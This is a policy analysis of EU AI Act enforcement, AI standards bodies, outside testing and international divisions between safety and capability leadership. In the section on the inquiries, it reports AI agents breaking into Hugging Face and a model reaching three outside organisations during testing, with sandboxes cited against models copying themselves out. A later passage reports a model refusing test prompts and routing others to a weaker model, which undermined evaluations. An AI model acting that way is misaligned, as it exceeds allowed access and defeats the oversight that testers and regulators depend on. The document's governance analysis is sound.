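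Developers must also leave a safety margin. If a developer considered a 50% success rate on some weapons-related task unacceptable, it might set its limit at 40%, in case its tests had underestimated the model's abilities. The code's greatest weakness is that it leaves both numbers to the developer, which has an interest in setting the limit high if it wants to release a model. But the developer must justify its choice to the AI Office, which can compare it with those of other companies.

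The rules on theft have a clearer American source, since the code names RAND's report on securing model weights as relevant guidance. The code requires protection against insiders and against outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Campos considers this essentially the same as RAND's "security level three". Anthropic had recently removed insider threats from its own version of that level, so the code requires more than Anthropic's policy did.

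Under the code, developers may also have to take into account information from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, if the AI Office endorses the network for that purpose. The code's recommended methods include red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do harm, both of which UK AISI uses. The overall procedure (identify a risk, analyse it, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it and check again) is much older, and Campos traces it to industries such as aviation, chemicals and nuclear power.

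### What the code requires of outside testing

The code also made outside testing, which had been voluntary, a commitment. Before a signatory releases a model with systemic risk, independent evaluators must test it in addition to the signatory's own staff. A signatory is exempt if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none.

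Samwald and colleagues suggest that testers need at least 20 business days for most of these risks. UK AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days. The comparison is inexact because the 20 days include designing the tests and analysing the results, but four days would be very little time for a new test.

Evaluators count as independent only if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it should easily meet this definition. It is less clear how much paid work for a developer would disqualify a group.

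After release, developers must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on disclosure, and can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These terms are more generous than many that evaluators have negotiated. METR, an American nonprofit, has also helped companies apply the code by releasing a free sample policy that follows its structure (METR, 2025).

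### How committees make formal standards

Nine experts finished the code's safety chapter in a little over nine months. They could work that quickly because the code is not a formal standard, so national standards bodies did not have to vote on it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then approved the code as a way of showing compliance.

Two committees write most of the relevant formal AI standards: ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which belongs to the two main international standards organisations, and the European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and Britain's BSI. Companies cannot vote, but their employees can join as experts through a national body.

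An international standard usually goes through four stages:

1. The national bodies vote on whether to start work on a proposal.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies send comments, and the experts revise the draft until there is consensus. This means that nobody important to the matter maintains a serious objection, so it does not require unanimity.
4. The national bodies vote, each with one vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count.

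If 21 of 30 participating members voted in favour and nine against, the draft would have the necessary two-thirds but still fail, because 30% had opposed it. The US has one vote, the same as a small country. Large companies can gain influence by paying employees to attend the meetings and write the text, often through several national bodies.

| | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
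| Members | National bodies worldwide | National bodies in Europe, including Britain's |
| Secretariat | ANSI, United States | Danish Standards, Denmark |
| First chair | Wael William Diab, then at Huawei | Sebastian Hallensleben, then at the German association VDE |
| Final vote | One vote for each national body | Larger countries' votes carry more weight |

The chair and secretariat have no extra vote, but they organise the work and can affect how quickly a draft moves. It is also hard to assign influence to countries. In SC 42, for example, the US held the secretariat while an employee of a Chinese company was chair.

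European standards can have a legal effect that international ones lack. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard to support a particular law. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard becomes harmonised. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the company, but the company does not have to prove from scratch that its method is good enough. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the AI Act relies heavily on such standards because it is built like a product safety law.

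The Commission asked JTC 21 in 2023 to deliver standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. One reason is that the EU was still negotiating the Act when the work began. Another is that the committee has to turn a duty to protect fundamental rights into technical requirements, which is harder than specifying the strength of a cable. It can adopt international standards, but these often address risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the Act addresses risks to the people affected.

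Companies would have found it difficult to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, without the standards. The EU has therefore postponed some of these rules until December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It did not change the date for the duties on general-purpose models. Developers can use the code of practice for those duties until a harmonised standard replaces it.

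### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission has had the powers listed in the table since 2 August 2026 and exercises them largely through the AI Office.

| Article of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so |
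| 93 | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model only to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means.

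UK AISI has no comparable right, but it often sees models earlier. The Act generally excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The AI Office may therefore be unable to demand access to a model until its release, when the public may already be exposed to its risks. Signatories must still send the office a safety report before releasing a model.

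### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of these powers is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, along with similar incidents at Anthropic, where a model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. If Benifei is right, the duty to report serious incidents either did not cover the break-in or did not work.

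In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient.

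Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company broke the law.

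Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. The exemption for research favours the companies, but the Act also requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

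Both companies also signed the code, which covers development and lists sandboxes (isolated environments) among the ways to stop a model from copying itself out of a company's systems. Having signed, they will find it harder to argue that internal testing is outside the EU's authority. But the code is a way to meet the Act's duties and cannot extend them, so a court could still decide that the research exemption applies.

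A formal investigation would probably take a long time. Christoph compares the Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against several large platforms within months but fined none of them in the first year.

### Whether the AI Office can judge the evidence itself

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 staff, fewer than the 100 that the code's drafters had recommended.

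Whether that is enough depends on how many models the duties cover. If ten providers each released three models a year, 36 people could spend about 14 person-months on each model. With 200 models a year, they could spend about two. The Commission can therefore help its evaluators as much by raising the threshold as by hiring.

The AI Office has had difficulty hiring. In autumn 2025, Transformer found that its advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, while UK AISI pays up to about $193,000 (£145,000). Low taxes for EU staff narrow the gap. The office can recruit only EU citizens, whereas UK AISI accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. UK AISI then employed about 250 people, around 90 of them technical. The AI Office had more than 125, but they also handled many other parts of the Act.

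The office can still check much of a company's evidence. Signatories must send the office all relevant test results, an explanation of their methods and at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. Suppose a company reported that its model failed 90% of hacking tasks, and the examples showed that a broken software tool had caused most of the failures. Without repeating the test, a competent evaluator could see that the company had underestimated the model.

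Judging whether a test was demanding enough is harder. The AI Office has no known equivalent of Zero Energy, which took five months to build. It can appoint outside experts, but Christoph warns that few people are qualified to assess frontier models. The office already has a small contract with METR and has used UK AISI's Inspect software. One early recruit to its safety unit came from the British institute, and at least two of its staff moved there in 2025.

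The AI Office can thus judge a company's report independently, but it still needs British and American methods to do so. It depends only slightly on Inspect, because the code is open and the office could maintain its own copy. Relying on another institute's unpublished findings would be riskier, since that institute might lose access to a model or its government might keep the results secret. According to the European Commission, experts consulted by the AI Office have urged the EU to strengthen its own ability to access and control frontier models.

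## What a split between safety and capability leadership would mean for standards

The EU can regulate the most capable AI models, but it depends on other countries for the models themselves and for most of the tests. Britain has the tests but neither the models nor, so far, the legal powers. Someone who thinks that such divisions will weaken safety standards could argue from three premises:

1. A standard for frontier models needs tested methods of measuring what the models can do.
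2. The countries and organisations that lead in safety research supply those methods.
3. Developers follow a standard only if a law, a buyer or their own interest gives them a reason to.

If this is right, a country that leads in safety but not in capability will have good tests, but no guaranteed access to the strongest models and little leverage over the companies that make them. The country that leads in capability will have that access and leverage, but will lack good tests if it neglects safety research.

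The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that are only partly true. One is that access and leverage belong to the country where the developer is based, but the EU can fine American companies that offer models in Europe. The other is that tests are hard to share across borders, but anyone can download UK AISI's Inspect testing software.

### Do standards need safety research?

Some standards depend on measuring models much more than others. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) distinguishes standards for terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing, and making systems work together. A process standard can require a company to have an incident plan even if no one measures its model. A limit on how well a model may perform at hacking is meaningless without a reliable hacking test.

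Regulators can write rules before the tests exist, as the EU did when its code of practice left each developer to choose its own levels of dangerous capability. The regulated company then does much of the measuring.

Tests also go out of date faster than formal standards are revised. Fort notes that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC usually revise a standard every five years. The first OpenAI models to beat UK AISI's Zero Energy network did so within months of its completion. A standard that named one hacking test would probably be obsolete long before its first revision. A standard would work better if it described how to choose and run a test, and left a technical body to replace the test as models improved.

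Safety institutes could be that body. Fort argues that they combine technical expertise with the standing of a government, already cooperate across borders, and can gather the views of domestic companies and researchers. Araujo and colleagues expected the institutes to pass their work to existing standards bodies, which could then work faster and better.

An institute can lead in research without leading in standards. Fort called UK AISI an international leader in AI safety but noted that it would need a wider mandate and more staff to take on standards. Burnham's request in November 2026 for proposals on international standards is a step toward that role.

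Fort compares three groups that could write international standards. The ten countries in the first row, together with the EU, signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024.

| Who writes the standard | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories, mostly US allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
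| The AI committee of ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are Fort's own judgements. The interpretability example is doubtful, because Fort also cites a NIST plan that lists interpretability among the subjects that need more basic science before anyone can standardise them. A few allies could draft a standard quickly and then submit it to ISO and IEC for wider agreement.

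Fort also hoped for an "AISI effect", in which other countries copy the institutes' standards because they respect the institutes, especially if the standards are binding in the institutes' own countries. Two years later, the institutes' network has published a guide to running benchmarks but no common safety thresholds, the example Fort gave for this group. Allied institutes seem to agree more easily on how to measure a danger than on how much of it to accept.

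### The Brussels effect

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford offered an explanation of why companies follow foreign rules. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU rules. If making a separate product for other markets is too much trouble, the company sells the European version everywhere, and the EU rule becomes global without a treaty.

Bradford (2021) listed five conditions for this in the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*. The table applies them to frontier AI models.

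| Condition | The EU's position on frontier models |
|---|---|
| A large consumer market | Strong, with at least 15% of the world AI market by a 2022 estimate |
| The capacity to make and enforce rules | Mixed, because the AI Office has few evaluators |
| The political will to make strict rules | Fairly strong, although the EU has postponed some of them |
| Targets that cannot move away | Fairly strong, because European users stay in Europe |
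| Products that are hard to vary between markets | Strong for training and security, weak for filters and labels |

The market estimate comes from *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which compares the profits a company would make outside the EU if it sold the EU version of its product everywhere or kept a separate version for other markets. Using one version saves the cost of maintaining a second, but the EU version may attract fewer customers and cost more to provide. Anderljung later helped write the safety chapter of the EU's code.

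Suppose a developer could earn €1,000 million outside Europe from a model that ignored EU rules. Selling the compliant model there instead would bring in €20 million less and cost €10 million more, leaving €970 million. If maintaining a second version cost €50 million, the developer would keep €950 million and would do better to sell the compliant model everywhere. If maintaining a second version cost €5 million, the developer would keep €995 million and would offer both.

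Whether European rules for frontier models spread to other markets depends on what they require. Rules on security and on testing during development should spread, because training a separate model for each market is very expensive, and a company that uses the same weights everywhere must protect them from theft everywhere. Companies can easily switch off a filter or a warning label outside Europe, so rules that require one probably won't spread unless customers elsewhere come to see it as a sign of quality.

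Foreign governments may also copy EU law, which is a separate kind of Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways this can happen: governments admire the law, the EU promotes it in international bodies, companies that already follow it lobby for the same rules at home, or the EU makes it a condition of trade. They found only one earlier EU regulation that spread through company lobbying. AI may provide a second example, because TechTarget reports that OpenAI asked California's governor to align the state's rules for frontier models with the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought state law was the most likely route to American federal rules.

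### How far have European rules spread?

The most common threat against strict regulation, that companies will leave, looks weak so far. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Regulation, mostly data protection law, was the likely main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release, although the Commission could not enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models during that period.

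Evidence that companies outside the EU have adopted the AI Act's rules is thinner than headlines suggest. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of companies citing the Act in their governance disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The figure comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, only 13% of which had a formal AI governance framework. Of that group, 53%, or about 205 companies, cited the Act. Roughly 96 of those, or 3% of the full sample, were headquartered outside the EU. Many of them must obey the Act anyway because people in Europe use their products, so citing it does not show that they adopted it voluntarily.

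Other studies searched developers' own documents for references to the Act and found few. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly, although providers still used the vocabulary of the EU's older data protection law. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found that references to the Act remained rare on Hugging Face, where most open-weight developers publish their models. Some developers mentioned it only to say it did not apply to them. Developers can comply with the law without mentioning it, so both studies are weak evidence about their behaviour.

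Better evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code. Its safety duties concern the models themselves, which these companies sell around the world.

In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford argued that foreign governments can do little to stop European rules from spreading. This is a weak point in the theory, and it matters more for AI than it did for food or chemicals. According to World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind*, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital regulation, and the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act after large technology companies objected. The article says that public sources cannot show how much the pressure contributed, since the EU also had real difficulty putting the rules into practice. The delay did not cover general-purpose models.

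The Recursive's *You can't regulate your way to AI sovereignty* adds that Europe relies on others for advanced chips and computing power, so a supplier could threaten Europe in return. Bradford's theory assumes that the seller wants the market and that its government will let it sell there, but in June 2026 the American government did not allow such sales.

### Access to open and closed models

On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. Bradford's point about products that are hard to vary between markets applied here too, but it extended the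 reach of an American rule, because Americans also lost access under an order aimed at foreigners.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the US government allowed some large American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order four days later. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days.

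No government could have recalled an open-weight model in this way. Before release, outsiders need permission to test a model, whether it is open-weight or closed. After release, they can test an open-weight model for as long as they like, but they can test a closed one only on the developer's terms.

Those terms can spoil a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 while it was publicly available. The model refused some test prompts and passed others to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score could partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers. Some testers also held back their secret questions because of Anthropic's new data retention policy.

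The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for all users at once, but may never learn of faults that outsiders had no chance to find.

### Four possible arrangements

The effect of a split on standards depends on who holds each kind of leadership. The table compares four possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who tests before release | Who sets the tests | Who complies | Evidence that it is happening |
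|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country leads in both | Its own agencies | Its own agencies | Its developers, and foreign ones that want its market | Other countries write its tests into their rules |
| Britain leads state testing, the US leads capability | US agencies, and UK AISI when developers and Washington allow it | Mainly UK AISI | Developers that choose to | UK AISI keeps early access, and developers fix what it finds |
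| China leads capability, safety research stays Western | Chinese authorities | Western institutes, mostly after release | Chinese developers follow Chinese rules, and foreign ones where they must | Chinese models stay ahead while other countries still rely on Western tests |
| Two blocs keep separate standards | Each bloc's own authorities | Each bloc | Developers follow their own bloc's rules | Neither bloc accepts the other's test results |

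### One country leads in both

The US is the country most likely to lead in both safety and capability, and its government also wants to lead in standards. The mandate of NIST's centre, CAISSI, is to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where "SI" is the government's term for AI. The aim is older than the term, since SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, quotes the same line with "AI" instead of "SI".

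Earlier American policy used different language. The White House's *US Gov National Standards Strategy 2023* (2023) promised a "rules-based and private sector-led approach" and criticised rival states for tilting a neutral playing field in their own favour. The U.S. Code's *International standards development* still describes openness, consensus and a balance of interests as critical to international standards. "Dominance" is consistent with these principles only if it means that other countries adopt American proposals because they judge them to be the best.

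The US would struggle to dominate in any other way. It has one vote in the ISO and IEC committee, like every other member. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect", in which US rules spread through the market, was unlikely because the US would probably not make stricter rules than the EU. A company that already meets a strict rule has no reason to change its product to meet a lenient one.

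NIST's published methods have been more successful. The institutes' network based its first guide on a NIST draft, which other countries could read, criticise and improve. They cannot do this with a classified test, so the administration's secrecy about testing works against its aim abroad.

The centre must also oppose burdensome foreign regulation, so other countries may suspect that even a technically sound American proposal is meant to keep the rules weak. Fort counts this kind of trust as part of a standard's legitimacy.

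If one country led in both safety and capability, its testers could see models early and get faults fixed before release. But outsiders could not independently check the results before then, and the government would be judging companies it wanted to succeed.

### Britain leads in testing and the US in capability

This is closest to the situation at the end of 2026, and Britain's position is weak. When Lutnick cut off foreign access in June, the British government spent a weekend asking for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that British companies that build on American models would fall behind if such bans became frequent.

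UK AISI then missed pre-release testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collects the reactions. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the missed test "just the start of what is to come" and thought it "unserious" to base British AI strategy on UK AISI for more than two years. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, it could see a British-led network of institutes, which needs early access to American models, as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

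Events since then give McBride's prediction only limited support. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, and in October the AI minister said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The US would also be worse off if Britain lost access permanently. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis, without making the US better prepared.

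Making tests compulsory, as the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex proposes, would help Britain less than it would help the EU. A developer that objected to a British law could leave the British market and lose much less revenue than it would by leaving the European one. Britain could get round this by supplying the methods for European rules. The EU's code already requires outside testing and lets the AI Office recognise guidance from the institutes' network, so a British test could become part of what American companies must do to sell in Europe.

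That would give Britain influence over the tests but not necessarily early access to the models. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. The G7 countries have discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. A firm American promise under such a scheme would protect UK AISI's access better than company consent alone, but countries outside the scheme would be even further behind.

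### China overtakes in capability

Chinese models are still some months behind, so the split is hypothetical. Its effects would depend mainly on whether Chinese companies kept publishing their models' weights.

If they did, Western institutes could still test the world's best models thoroughly, but usually after release, when criminals could download them too. The institutes could publish warnings and help defenders prepare, but they could not have a model withdrawn.

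If Chinese companies stopped releasing their models openly, Western institutes would know much less about those models. The institutes have no known agreements to test closed Chinese models before release, whereas Chinese regulators can examine a model before the public uses it. Chinese companies might well stop, because a company with the best model has less reason to give it away than one trying to catch up.

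European law would also have less force over an open-weight developer. A company that sells access to a model loses revenue if the EU excludes it, but one that gives its model away may earn little in Europe anyway, and Europeans could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

Chinese rules would not automatically replace Western ones. In 2021 Bradford thought a "Beijing effect" would take a long time to emerge, because a country's capacity to regulate depends more on income per person than on the size of its economy. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to be weak because companies often make separate products for China already, but they thought Chinese exports could carry some rules abroad. An open-weight model is such an export, because people who download it also get the refusals and political limits its developer trained into it, unless they remove them.

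The argument's claim that a capability leader without safety research lacks tests is weakest in China's case. China already has a large body of safety research, and its laboratories can use whatever Western institutes publish. They could not use the secret tests, which include the most dangerous tasks. The West would then have an interest in sharing some of those tests, since a Chinese company that found a danger before release could prevent harm everywhere.

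### Two blocs keep separate standards

Political scientists and lawyers disagree about whether rival standards can last. According to Bradford, the political scientist Daniel Drezner says great powers that disagree will create competing standards and then look for allies until one standard wins. Bradford replies that lasting rivalry never develops where the conditions for the Brussels effect exist, because companies follow the stricter rule.

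Bradford's reply works only for companies that sell in both blocs. Siegmann and Anderljung illustrate this with chemicals and metals. European chemical rules spread widely because the same companies sold chemicals around the world, but European metal rules did not, because most metal companies sold within one region. Closed AI models would be like metals if governments stopped companies from selling them across the divide, though open-weight models would still cross it.

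It is also unclear which bloc is stricter. China has tighter rules on political content, while the EU's code goes further on outside testing. Bradford acknowledges that technology companies do not apply China's stricter speech rules elsewhere, because their customers would object. A strict rule spreads only if people in other countries tolerate it, so AI companies could follow the same rules on biological weapons across countries but different rules on speech.

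Standards officials have tried to avoid complete separation. The American standards body ANSI told a congressional hearing in 2022 that it had encouraged China to take part in international organisations instead of writing its own standards, according to AIP's *Science Committee Rejects ‘Heavy-Handed’ Strategies for International Technical Standards*. ANSI did not think China's growing participation threatened American influence.

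Fort's more modest proposal is that the US and China begin with procedures, such as how a company should respond to an incident, because these build trust and do not require agreement on how much risk is acceptable. The incident-reporting channel that the two governments agreed to open in September 2026 fits this approach. If they can agree on what counts as an incident, they could keep separate tests and still receive some of each other's warnings.

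### Could a split be useful?

The best argument for a split is that a tester in another country has less to gain from a lenient result. A government whose economy depends on its AI companies may not want to hear that their newest models are dangerous. Britain, which controls no frontier developer, has less to lose from publishing an unwelcome finding about OpenAI than the American centre, which belongs to a department that promotes American business.

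A split also lets countries specialise. Britain does not need to spend hundreds of billions of pounds on data centres to write a good test, and a method that one country publishes is available to all. Independent testers are less likely to make the same mistake.

However, a foreign tester has other reasons to be lenient. If it needs a company's permission to see the next model, it has reason not to annoy the company. Britain also wants investment from American AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund British research. A tester from a rival country might instead be too harsh, so Chinese developers have reason to be wary of American evaluations.

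Independence is also of little use without access to the models. Suppose ten new models each have one serious fault. A lenient home tester sees all ten models but reports only seven of the faults. A stricter foreign tester reports every fault it finds but sees only five of the models, so it exposes fewer faults than the home tester. If a law or treaty guaranteed the foreign tester access to all ten, it would report all ten faults, including the three the home tester withheld.
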